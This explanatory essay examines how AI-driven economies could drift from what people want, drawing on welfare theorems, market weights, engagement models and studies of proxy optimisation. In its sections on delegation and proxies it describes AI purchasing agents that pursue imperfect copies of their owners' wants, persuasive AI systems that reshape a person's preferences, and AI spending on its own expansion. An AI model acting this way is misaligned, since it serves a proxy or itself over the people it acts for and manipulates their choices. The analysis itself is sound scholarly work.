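# How AI-driven economies might diverge from what people actually want

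## What markets are supposed to do with people's wants

In a market economy, what gets made depends on what people buy. Households buy what they like best among the things they can afford, firms make whatever they expect to sell for more than it costs them, and prices adjust until supply roughly matches demand. Welfare economics studies when such a system serves people well, and its main results were developed when people made the choices and machines were equipment. If AI systems did most of the work, made many of the purchases and built their own successors, several of the conditions behind those results would be in doubt. An economy could then keep growing while what it produced matched people's wants less and less.

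A woman buys a pair of walking boots for £90. If boots have been selling faster than usual, the shopkeeper reorders early and stops discounting, and the wholesaler places a bigger order with the factory. The factory's owner sees that boots are now more profitable than sandals, so she moves some leather and a few machinists from sandals to boots. A bag maker two towns away finds that the price of leather has risen and switches his cheaper line to canvas. Along with a few thousand similar purchases, the woman's has helped change the work people do in places she has never heard of.

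The only information that travelled up that chain was that somebody preferred these boots to anything else £90 could buy. The sale doesn't record whether she would still have bought them had she known that they leak, or that a man with only £20 needed boots more than she did. Everyone along the chain also assumes that the boots are for a person to wear.

Economists use "preference" for what a person would choose or rank higher. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what somebody buys or does, and an informed preference is one that the person holds knowing the facts and free of manipulation. The woman's revealed preference was for the boots, but her informed preference may well have been for a different pair. When people complain that a market sold them something they didn't want, they usually have informed preferences in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes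 a continuing dispute over whether economists mean the everyday mental notion of preference or a technical concept of their own. It also describes preferentialism, the view that satisfying people's preferences is the only thing good in itself. Well-known objections to treating choice, preference and welfare as the same thing are that people sometimes act from duty against their own inclination, and sometimes prefer to take on a harm so that somebody else escapes it.

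### The two welfare theorems

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which every market clears and no single buyer or seller can influence prices. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain assumptions.

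The assumptions are demanding. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given. Markets must be complete, which means that everything people care about has a price, including goods delivered next year and flood insurance. Side effects, such as smoke from the boot factory, must also have a price. Buyers must know what they are buying, and their preferences must not change while they trade. A mild technical condition, local nonsatiation, requires that however well off a person is, she would prefer some small change to her basket of goods.

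The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a planner proposes a rearrangement that leaves one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded her new basket at the going prices, or she would already have bought it. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and spent the change on something slightly better. Write p for the prices, x for what each person has in equilibrium and x′ for what the planner proposes. Summing over everyone gives Σ p·x′ > Σ p·x, so the proposal costs more in total than the equilibrium. But firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so no feasible arrangement can be worth more, and the planner's proposal is impossible.

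The step "otherwise she would already have bought it" works only if the person who picks the basket is also the person whose life it is meant to improve.

Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, gave very general conditions under which an equilibrium exists at all. One version of these conditions requires every individual to start with positive quantities of goods, so it would seem not to cover people who owned nothing and whose labour nobody wanted to hire.

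Real markets routinely fail to meet these conditions. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, a competitive equilibrium is generally inefficient, even compared with what a government with no better information could achieve. The economy was already flawed before AI, so any case for worry has to be that AI widens particular gaps or opens new ones.

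Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping anyone else would mean taking something from the owner. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, repeated several earlier economists' point that Pareto efficiency cannot by itself guide social policy. To choose among efficient outcomes, a society needs some form of preference aggregation, a way of combining many people's preferences into one outcome.

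The second welfare theorem is the standard reply. Any Pareto-efficient outcome can be reached as a competitive equilibrium if someone first redistributes what people own. A society could use transfers to settle who should have how much, and leave decisions about what to produce to the market. The hope that AI can be left to make the economy as rich as possible, with governments sharing out the proceeds afterwards, implicitly relies on this theorem.

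The second welfare theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first. Preferences must be convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as much as either one alone. Production must also be convex, which rules out increasing returns to scale. Software breaks that condition when it is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy. The transfers must be lump sums, so that people can't change the amount by behaving differently, and governments rarely know enough about individuals to set them. The historian of economics Mark Blaug called the theorem a fairy tale for practical purposes.

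### Prices as carriers of knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes a different case for markets, one that depends much less on perfect conditions. Friedrich Hayek objected to analyses that start from known preferences and resources, because nobody knows all of them. The relevant knowledge is scattered among individuals in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. One manager knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central board cannot collect this knowledge in statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

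Hayek used tin to explain how prices work. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it, without knowing which of the two happened. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to their substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications", in which each producer watches a few pointers move. He was impressed that tens of thousands of strangers moved in the right direction without orders, though he did not claim that the adjustments were perfect, and he thought economists had judged prices by a misleading standard.

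Hayek's argument can hold even when many of the theorems' assumptions fail. But he admired how little information a price needs to carry, and that becomes a problem in an economy full of machine buyers. A tin user cannot tell from the price whether the extra demand came from people who want more tinned food, a purchasing system that misread its owner's instructions, or machines buying parts for more machines, and he uses less tin in each case. Hayek was also concerned with how to use resources for ends whose relative importance only the individuals concerned know. A person who hands her shopping to software must first get some of that knowledge across to it.

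### When the chooser is not the person

Both theorems rest on a usually unstated assumption that people make choices and their welfare counts, while everything else is a tool or a commodity. *Post-AGI Economies*, an April 2026 preprint by Elija Perrier, restates the first theorem for economies where that division is no longer clear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Perrier sorts artificial systems into tools, delegates that choose on somebody's behalf, self-directed agents whose own welfare counts, and beings whose welfare counts for some other reason, such as sentience. He does not claim that any present system has welfare, and he treats the sorting as something a society has to decide before trade begins. An outcome that is efficient under one sorting may be inefficient under another.

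Delegation undermines the old proof the most. An AI agent, in the usual economic sense, is an AI system that plans and acts with little supervision, including buying and selling. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. If the agent chooses the basket, we can no longer conclude that the principal would have bought a better one if she could afford it. The delegation gap is the difference between what the agent pursues and what its principal wants.

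Perrier's restated theorem has seven conditions, and efficiency follows if all of them hold. Price-taking buyers who get the best they can within their budgets, and local nonsatiation, carry over from the classical version. The rest spell out what used to go without saying:

- The question of whose welfare counts has a fixed answer before exchange.
- Rights that bear on people's freedom to choose have a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
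- Agents want what their principals want, or something corrects the gap.
- Nobody tampers with another's beliefs or tastes without paying compensation or answering to a regulator.
- Every exchange puts a price on quality, origin and liability, so that buyers are not paying the same for the authentic and the fake.

If one of these fails, the outcome might still be efficient, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

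Perrier also derives a limit on how much welfare a principal can lose by delegating to a bad agent. Let W be the principal's welfare from a basket, U the agent's score for it, and D = U − W the gap. The agent buys the affordable basket with the highest U, so the principal's loss is at most D(bought) − D(best), which cannot exceed twice the size of the largest gap on any affordable basket. If the agent's scores are always within 5 points of the principal's own, she loses at most 10, because the agent may overrate what it buys by 5 and underrate the best option by 5. When agents hire further agents, the final gap is the sum of the discrepancies added at each link.

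This result is useful, but its conditions are hard to meet. It requires a common scale for the agent's scores and the principal's welfare, which nobody has, and the gap must stay small on every affordable basket, including strange ones far from anything the agent learned from. The condition about correcting the gap is also stronger than it looks. It requires an added cost under which the agent would choose only things the principal would have chosen, which comes close to assuming the problem is solved. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of the agent's reward model (the learned scoring rule that guides it) as remedies, but gives no evidence of how well they would work.

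He grants that delegation, manipulation and unverifiable quality are old market failures, but argues that cheap artificial agents change how common and how large they are. That seems right, and it makes the theorem more useful as a checklist of conditions for efficiency than as a new finding. The checklist needs to be used with care, because Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be best. Fixing only one failure could therefore, in principle, make matters worse.

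*Post-AGI Economies*, a second preprint that Perrier (2026) released in June, turns to the second theorem. Here the seven conditions are necessary for the standard proof that prices, transfers and an assignment of rights will bring about the chosen outcome, though some other method might prove it without them. The clearest condition concerns timing. A government announces the scheme, pays out the transfers, and then people trade. Suppose that between the payment and the trading, a persuasive AI system changes what a pensioner wants. She spends her transfer and the market clears, but the result is not the one the transfer was meant to produce, because it serves a preference that the system gave her after the payment.

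Other conditions cover rights that no sum of money can replace, systems that rewrite or copy themselves partway through, and AI systems whose choices shift with context and so fit no single ranking. The last seems to matter mainly if AI systems themselves count as having welfare, whereas the manipulation problem arises even if only people do. Perrier concludes that sharing out wealth can be separated from producing it efficiently only where the conditions hold. Elsewhere, redistribution would also need rules on rights and manipulation. Both papers are recent, purely theoretical preprints by a single author, and other economists have had only months to look for mistakes in them.

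### Three ways an economy can diverge

An economy can depart from what people want by giving their wants the wrong weights. A person's purchasing-power weight is the influence their wants have on production through what they can spend. The man with £20 has a small weight, so he has little effect on what the boot factory makes. By the standards of both theorems, the market is still working properly. Every market can clear, every buyer can choose perfectly, and the outcome can be Pareto efficient while production caters almost entirely to a few rich people.

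A market can also register wants inaccurately. This usually happens when somebody pursues a proxy objective, a measurable target such as profit or the time users spend on an app, in place of what people want. Perrier's example is a purchasing agent that learned its owner's tastes from noisy feedback, and so buys whatever scores well on an imperfect copy of them. Manipulation is another cause, because sales stop reflecting informed preferences when a seller changes what people ask for. Getting money to the right people does not solve these problems, since the man could receive another £70 and have an agent spend it on boots that leak.

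The remaining possibility is that production stops leading to anything a person wants. In the classical model this cannot last, because every firm's profits belong to some person, who spends them on things she values. Even a factory that makes machines for other machine factories ultimately helps produce something a person buys, such as boots or dinner. That would change only if the final buyer were something other than a person, such as an AI system that spends on its own expansion.

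The boundary is blurry. An owner who wants her machines to multiply for its own sake still has a want, so her economy is a case of wrong weights. And if a society decided that AI systems have welfare, output that serves them would no longer count as serving nobody. Neither of Perrier's papers gives an example of production that has lost all its human customers, which is by far the most speculative of the three possibilities.

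## How purchasing power decides whose wants count

Shoppers in a market look after themselves and firms pursue profit, without trying to maximise anything for society as a whole. *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1960) shows that the competitive equilibrium they reach is nevertheless one a planner would choose to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. The weights depend on what people can spend.

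### The sum behind the prices

Economists represent a person's preferences by a utility, a number that is higher for baskets of goods the person likes better. Takashi Negishi proved that an equilibrium gives the largest feasible weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more pound. If an extra pound adds less utility for people who already have plenty, the rich have larger weights.

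DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, derived the weights in a few lines. Assume that the equilibrium does maximise some weighted sum, and move a little bread from Joan to Karim. A small move cannot change the sum, because otherwise either the move or its reverse would raise it. So Joan's weight times the utility she loses must equal Karim's weight times the utility he gains. Both of them have been buying bread until the last slice was worth exactly what it cost, so the utility of a slice to each of them is its price times his or her marginal utility of income. They pay the same price, which cancels, and what remains is

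α_Joan / α_Karim = (Karim's marginal utility of income) / (Joan's marginal utility of income).

If a pound adds ten times as much to Karim's utility as to Joan's, her utility counts ten times as much as his. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper concluded that the people who need goods least count most.

Negishi's proof starts with the planner and works toward the market. For any set of weights, the planner has a best plan, and there are prices at which that plan matches supply with demand and gives every firm as much profit as it can make. But at those prices, the plan usually gives some people goods that cost more than their incomes and others goods that cost less. Negishi's adjustment rule lowers the weight of anyone who overspends and raises the weight of anyone with money left over, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights leaves everyone spending exactly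 what they have. The weights are therefore whatever numbers make the plan fit people's incomes. The proof assumes that production has no increasing returns. Like one version of Arrow and Debreu's proof, it also assumes that everyone starts with some goods, so nobody has a weight of zero.

These weights depend on how we scale each person's utility. If we doubled all of Karim's utility numbers, his weight would halve and nothing in the economy would change. To conclude that the rich count for more, we have to assume that a pound benefits them less. HET Website's *The Paretian System* traces this assumption to Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians. Most people believe it, but we cannot establish it from market data.

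### The same result in pounds

A special case avoids that difficulty. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, describe a Fisher market, in which each buyer arrives with a budget m_i, the supply of goods is fixed, and each buyer takes the best basket her budget allows. The equilibrium solves

max Σ m_i log u_i,

subject only to the rule that nobody can hand out more than there is. This is the Eisenberg–Gale programme, and m_i is a purchasing-power weight in its purest form. The equilibrium prices come out of the same calculation, since the price of a good is the amount by which the sum would rise if there were slightly more of it.

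Suppose the two customers from the boot shop, the woman with £90 and the man with £20, are the only buyers for 110 sacks of flour, and flour is all they want. If x is the number of sacks she gets, 90 log x + 20 log(110 − x) is largest at x = 90, so she gets 90 sacks and he gets 20. Now suppose he is starving and each sack is worth ten times as much to him. His term becomes 20 log(10(110 − x)), which is the old term plus a constant, so he still gets 20 sacks, however badly he needs flour compared with her.

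*Matching Markets* (2021) gives a reason why budgets have to be the weights. If we replaced the woman with two people who had her tastes and £45 each, total demand would be the same, so together they should get what she got. Weighting by budgets ensures this, but it also means that ten people sharing £90 have no more influence on production than one person with the same tastes and £90.

Because of the logarithm, the sum measures percentage gains. A 1% improvement for someone with £900 counts about as much as a 10% improvement for someone with £90.

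The result originally covered only linear utilities, in which every unit of a good is worth the same to a buyer as the last. Edmund Eisenberg extended it, as *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) records, but his proof in *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) needs two strong conditions. First, each person's income must be fixed in advance. Eisenberg admitted that this was less general than one would wish, because in a whole economy wages and profits depend on the prices the programme is supposed to find. Second, utilities must scale with the basket, so that twice as much of everything gives exactly twice the utility. At given prices, a person with such a utility spends the same fraction of her budget on food whether she is rich or poor, which real households don't do.

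Without the second condition, the population's total demand may not look like any consistent person's. For example, it can appear to favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Even when total demand looks consistent, it can mislead. Economists often treat a population as one "representative consumer" whose purchases match everyone's combined. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, constructed a community with equal incomes in which doubling one price did far more harm than the representative consumer's demand implied. Compensating each real consumer would have required total income to be 56% higher than compensating the representative consumer would. He also showed that errors this large cannot occur when the representative consumer's tastes scale in Eisenberg's way.

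### Workers and owners

In an example that meets both conditions, an economy produces output worth 100. Workers earn 60 and spend 80% of it on basics such as food and housing. Machine owners earn 40 and spend 30% on basics. Then automation doubles output, and most of the income goes to the owners. Prices stay the same, so the money figures also measure quantities.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
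| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 20 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 180 |
| Workers' spending on basics | 48 | 16 |
| Owners' spending on basics | 12 | 54 |
| Total basics | 60 | 70 |
| Basics as a share of output | 60% | 35% |

Tastes have not changed, and workers and owners each spend the same fraction of their income on basics as before. But the workers' share of the spending has fallen from 60% to 10%. If the two groups had kept their old shares of the larger output, the economy would have produced 120 of basics. Instead it produces 70, and the other 50 goes into things that owners buy.

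Workers are worse off, with a third of the basics they had. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because efficiency is judged against other ways of using today's output of 200, not against how people lived last year.

If there are few owners, each has much more influence than a worker. With 90 workers and 10 owners, each owner starts with six times the influence of a worker and ends with 81 times.

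The example probably understates the change in what gets made, because owners in it consume four and a half times as many basics as before. If they still bought 12, basics would fall to 28, or 14% of output. But the example also leaves out falling prices. If automation cut the price of basics by two thirds, the workers' 16 would buy as much as their 48 used to. A person's weight can shrink without her becoming poorer if the things she buys get cheaper as fast as her income falls.

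The size of the shift is invented, but the weights do change in real economies. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the real incomes of the poorer half of Americans had barely grown over the previous four decades, while those of the top 1% had doubled and those of the top 0.01% had quadrupled. He attributed this partly to automation and partly to trade, taxes, weaker unions and corporate market power. He also expected some AI to reduce inequality, for instance by displacing well-paid radiologists.

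### Votes and social preferences

Elections weight people differently from markets. If the 90 workers and 10 owners voted on what share of output should be basics, and each voted for the share of their own spending that goes to basics, the result would be 80% both before and after the automation. The owners would have to accept a mix that doesn't suit them, whereas in the market both groups can buy what they like, within the limits of their money. Buchanan (1954) compared individual choice under the two systems, treating each as an ideal type.

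Majority voting can also fail to identify a best option. Suppose three people must decide whether a spare factory makes boots, sandals or bags. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers sandals, then bags, then boots, and the third prefers bags, then boots, then sandals. Two of the three prefer boots to sandals, two prefer sandals to bags, and two prefer bags to boots, so each option loses to another.

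Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking runs into some such trouble once there are at least three options. Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, lists the conditions that cannot all hold together:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does society.
- How society ranks A against B depends only on how people rank those two.
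- No one person's ranking always decides.

Boettke and Leeson write in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* that only a single will can guarantee that a society's choices are rational.

James Buchanan argued in a second 1954 article, *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, that Arrow had set the wrong test. In his view, only individuals have preferences and can be consistent or inconsistent, so there is no social preference that a market or an election could get right. He wrote that voting and the market both rest on an individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017, in *Quotation of the Day*). He and Gordon Tullock later started from the same premise, that only individuals choose, in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*.

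Buchanan seems right that no social preference exists for prices to reveal. But that also rules out a common defence of markets, since nobody can then justify a pattern of production by claiming that society wanted it. We can say only that people with certain tastes and budgets bought certain things. We can still ask how the workers in the example are doing, because that is a question about individuals. According to the New York Review of Books, Amartya Sen devoted much of *Rationality and Freedom* to answering criticisms of this kind.

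### Efficiency alongside destitution

Sen had made a simpler objection in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), that an economy can be Pareto efficient with some people in misery and others in luxury. The Eisenberg–Gale programme does very little to prevent this. Although the logarithm of a person's utility falls without limit as she approaches having nothing, her weight in the programme shrinks along with her budget. If the man in the flour example had £1 and the woman £109, he would get one sack out of 110, and the outcome would be as efficient as before.

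Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, regards prices as hints about what people value. If enough customers insist on eggs from well-treated hens, for example, farmers will supply them. But prices can diverge from ethical values because customers can only act on what they know, and sellers can often hide how they make things. Many things people value also have no price of their own. A job provides company, status and structure as well as a wage, and someone who loses it cannot buy these separately, so the wage understates the loss.

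Korinek also objects to economists who judge efficiency and leave distribution to politicians. He finds only two cases in which this works. In the first, governments can compensate losers through lump-sum transfers, which he says do not exist in practice. In the second, society cares only about total income and not about who gets it, so an innovation that cost a cleaner £1,000 and gained a billionaire £1,001 would count as an improvement. He calls this position strict utilitarianism and considers it a fringe view.

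Negishi's sum leads to the same result. An extra pound raises the billionaire's utility by her marginal utility of income, and her weight is one divided by that number, so the pound adds one to the sum. It also adds one if the cleaner gets it. So at going prices, a small change raises the market's implicit sum whenever it raises total income, no matter who receives it. Korinek thinks most of us would say that a minimum-wage worker's loss of a dollar outweighs a billionaire's gain of one, but the Negishi weights cancel this difference.

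He says that he relies only on values that the vast majority share, but he offers no survey as evidence. His argument about invention is stronger. The first welfare theorem concerns how well an economy uses the resources it has, and gives no reason to expect the market to lead inventors to the technologies that would do people the most good. An inventor hoping to profit will look at who can pay. In the example, spending on basics rises from 60 to 70 while spending on everything else rises from 40 to 130, so inventors have more reason to work on better yachts than on cheaper bread.

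One reason the market's valuation so often wins, according to Korinek, is that a price is a single visible number, while moral considerations are many and vague. He adds that when people disagree about whether a business is wrong, the person with the fewest scruples is the most likely to take it up.

### In what sense a market aggregates preferences

A market aggregates preferences in the sense that it turns many people's preferences into one outcome. Hammond, in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, classes it as a "non-binary" social choice rule. Such a rule picks an outcome from those available without ranking every pair of them, so it does not produce the social ranking that Arrow showed to be impossible. Hammond adds that economists usually define the rule only for private goods and for people who care solely about their own consumption, which excludes, for example,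 a worker's wish that her neighbours had enough to eat.

Under Eisenberg's conditions, the budget-weighted sum does provide a ranking. It avoids Arrow's theorem partly because the conditions restrict the tastes people may have, and partly because it uses more information than Arrow allowed. Arrow's rules may use only which of two baskets a person prefers, but the budget-weighted sum also uses how many times larger one basket would have to be for the person to like it as much as the other.

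We cannot use this ranking to judge whether a change in incomes was good, because the weights change along with the incomes. In the example, the workers' baskets shrink to a third of their old size and the owners' grow to four and a half times theirs. With the old weights, the workers lose 60 × log 3, or about 66, and the owners gain 40 × log 4.5, or about 60, so the economy has got slightly worse even though output has doubled. With the new weights, the loss is about 22 and the gain about 271, so the same change counts as a large improvement. Each outcome maximises the sum weighted by its own distribution of income, and the theory of markets gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of weights.

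Choosing between outcomes that favour different people requires a judgement about how much each person should count. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argued that any verdict on AI for society as a whole has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, and should do so explicitly. He wanted the public to decide these weights democratically. Buchanan's followers might point out that a democracy has no social preference to consult either, but the market's weights still aren't neutral, because they come from the existing distribution of income.

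## Where profit departs from what customers want

Under the conditions of the first welfare theorem, a bootmaker who pursues profit serves her customers about as well as their budgets allow, so profit works as a proxy for what they want. Companies funded by advertising pursue a different proxy, engagement, which is the time people spend on an app and how often they click, reply or share.

Both proxies went wrong in familiar ways long before AI systems used them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system's goals with writing a contract, since both require someone to turn an intention into workable rules. The paper calls an AI system misaligned whenever the reward it acts on differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that definition, a pricing system that maximises profit exactly as its owner asked is misaligned wherever profit and welfare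 differ.

### Gaps that need no AI

Companies don't have to pay for some of the harm they cause. Suppose that tanning the leather for a pair of boots does £15 of damage to a river, and that a filter costing £5 a pair would prevent it. The people who lose their fish live downstream and don't buy the boots, so a tannery that fits the filter has higher costs and no extra sales. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing this kind of harm. If the tannery had to pay a tax of £15 a pair for the damage, it would save £10 a pair by fitting the filter.

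Market power makes profit diverge from what customers want, even when all buyers get exactly what they paid for. For example, a bootmaker with no rivals might have costs of £30 a pair and ten possible customers, who value a pair at £100, £90, £80 and so on down to £10. If she has to charge them all the same price, her most profitable price is £70, at which she sells four pairs and makes a profit of £160. The customers who value boots at £60, £50 and £40 go without, although each would pay more than the boots cost to make.

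A market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality, as George Akerlof showed in 1970 with used cars. Suppose customers value a sound pair of boots at £100 and a leaky pair at £40, the pairs cost £60 and £30 to make, and nobody can tell them apart in the shop. If half the boots are sound, a buyer will pay up to the average value, £70. At that price, an honest maker earns £10 a pair and a cheat earns £40. As more makers cheat, the average value falls. Once fewer than a third of the boots are sound, no buyer will pay the £60 that a sound pair costs to make, and only leaky boots remain.

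In these three cases, people's wants are fixed, and the problem is how firms respond to them. Firms can also influence what people want.

### Galbraith, Hayek and the origin of wants

John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that in rich countries wants increasingly depend on the production that satisfies them. He called this the dependence effect. People copy what their neighbours buy, and firms spend heavily on advertising to make them want more. If firms create the wants that their goods satisfy, he reasoned, those wants cannot justify producing more. He thought this helped explain why America had abundant private goods but neglected public services, which had no comparable advertising.

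Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepting that most wants are not innate but denying that this made them unimportant. He argued that beyond food, shelter and sex, we learn nearly everything we want from seeing what others enjoy. Hardly anyone wants a particular novel before somebody has written it, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek also accused Galbraith of treating the claim that wants depend on production as if it meant that producers determine them. Each producer is one influence among many, and its rivals are trying to persuade the same customers of something else.

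Hayek seems right that a want's origin doesn't settle its worth. His other argument rests on how much control a seller has, which can change. An advertiser in 1961 put up the same poster for everyone, whereas a social media company can choose each item for each person and immediately see how they react. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a version of Galbraith's point about AI systems, which can persuade people and rearrange their choices while responding to them, and so become good at satisfying wants they helped create. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

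It is easier to make progress by asking whether people are glad, on reflection, that they acted on a want, wherever it came from.

### Impulses and considered wishes

A party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps may be hoping that her host will take the bowl away, but he could conclude that she loves them and refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of social media around this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They split each user into an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a considered self, which thinks ahead. They treat the considered self's wishes as the user's real ones.

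While the user is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she remains interested with probability q, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. But when she has had enough, she can leave only if the last item didn't hook her impulsive self. Each item does so with probability p, which the model calls moreishness. She therefore stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and these cost her time and give her nothing. Altogether,

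value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.3 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views ten items and gains 3. At p = 0.5, she views eleven and gains 2. At p = 0.75, she views thirteen and gains nothing, and above that she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the platform can change only moreishness, sessions are always longest at the point where the user's gain has fallen to zero. As the platform raised p, it would see engagement climb until the user suddenly deleted her account.

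It could also have got her to view thirteen items by showing her things that held her interest for longer. With q at about 0.923 and no moreishness, she would view thirteen and gain 3.9. Someone who saw only session lengths could not tell this case from the one in which she gained nothing.

The platform in the model aims to make its users happy, and it goes wrong only because it treats their behavior as evidence of what they want. Moreishness is not always bad, since things that grab people are often enjoyable too. If v in the example rises by 0.4 times p, the user does best at a p of 0.5, where she gains 4. Her gain falls back to zero at a p of about 0.87, where sessions are longest.

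The model assumes that people's considered preferences are the ones to satisfy, which is debatable because people can also value idle enjoyment. But data from Twitter suggest that the conflict is real, at least for politics. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users read both sets in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

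Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets higher overall, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings among the newest tweets. They rated the political tweets that the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the date-ordered list. The ranking also favoured tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer. So a system with detailed predictions about each user kept people on the site longer than a list sorted by date, but by their own ratings the tweets it showed them were hardly better.

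Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted. The result was less angry, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Giving users what they say they want may therefore help them without helping the people they dislike. The evidence is limited because the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the re-sorting used only about twenty tweets per person.

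### Products that people use and wish away

In the model of impulses, a user can always protect herself by staying away. That protection fails if staying away gets worse as other people join. Suppose a student's well-being is 10 when nobody has an app. Once all her friends have it, her well-being is 4 if she stays out and 6 if she joins. She joins, and the company counts her as a satisfied customer, even though she would be better off if nobody had the app.

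Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with TikTok and Instagram. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without each app. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later draw a random sum and make the offer only to those whose answers implied that they would accept it. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages:

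| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want if others on campus are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone on campus to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What users and nonusers together would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

The top row is close to what economists usually measure, and it makes both apps look valuable. About 90% of users wanted to be paid to give up the app while others kept it. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have the app switched off for the whole campus, themselves included. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, most on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, which isn't a social app.

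These apps do an unpriced harm to nonusers that, unusually, pushes them to join. By contrast, when a boot factory pollutes a river, the pollution doesn't push people downstream to buy its boots.

The result is stronger for some measures than others. Instagram's $6 is small, and fewer than half its users would have paid anything. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. That seems inconsistent with the 60% who would pay to be rid of it on campus, though the 60% were considering only four weeks on one campus. College students may also fear missing out more than most people do. Still, the experiment gives a clear case in which people buy things they wish did not exist.

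### Why stronger optimisation can make things worse

When profit leaves out something customers want, a firm that gets better at pursuing profit may do more harm as well as more good, and the extra good may not far outweigh the extra harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens.

In a small version of their model, a firm divides its effort between the style of a boot, which customers see in the shop, and its sturdiness, which they don't. We score both against an ordinary pair, so a negative score means worse than ordinary. The firm's budget lets the two scores add up to 4. A customer's annoyance with the looks of her boots is 8 for an ordinary pair, halves with each extra point of style and doubles with each point lost. Her annoyance with leaks depends on sturdiness in the same way. The firm maximises style because that is what sells boots.

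| Style | Sturdiness | Annoyance with looks | Annoyance with leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.1 | 32 | 32.1 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.03 | 128 | 128 |

Each step looks like progress by the firm's own measure. A firm that can manage only the first step leaves its customers better off. A better optimiser goes on to the third row and cancels the improvement, and an even better one makes boots that nobody would have designed on purpose.

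The general theorem covers any number of attributes and any objective that leaves out at least one of them. It assumes that the person would like more of every attribute and that resources are limited, so that eventually more of one means less of another. Two further conditions produce the bad result:

- Take all the feasible situations that are at least as good for the person as some chosen level. This set must be compact for every level, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this to hold.
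- Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If its floor is high, the damage stops there.

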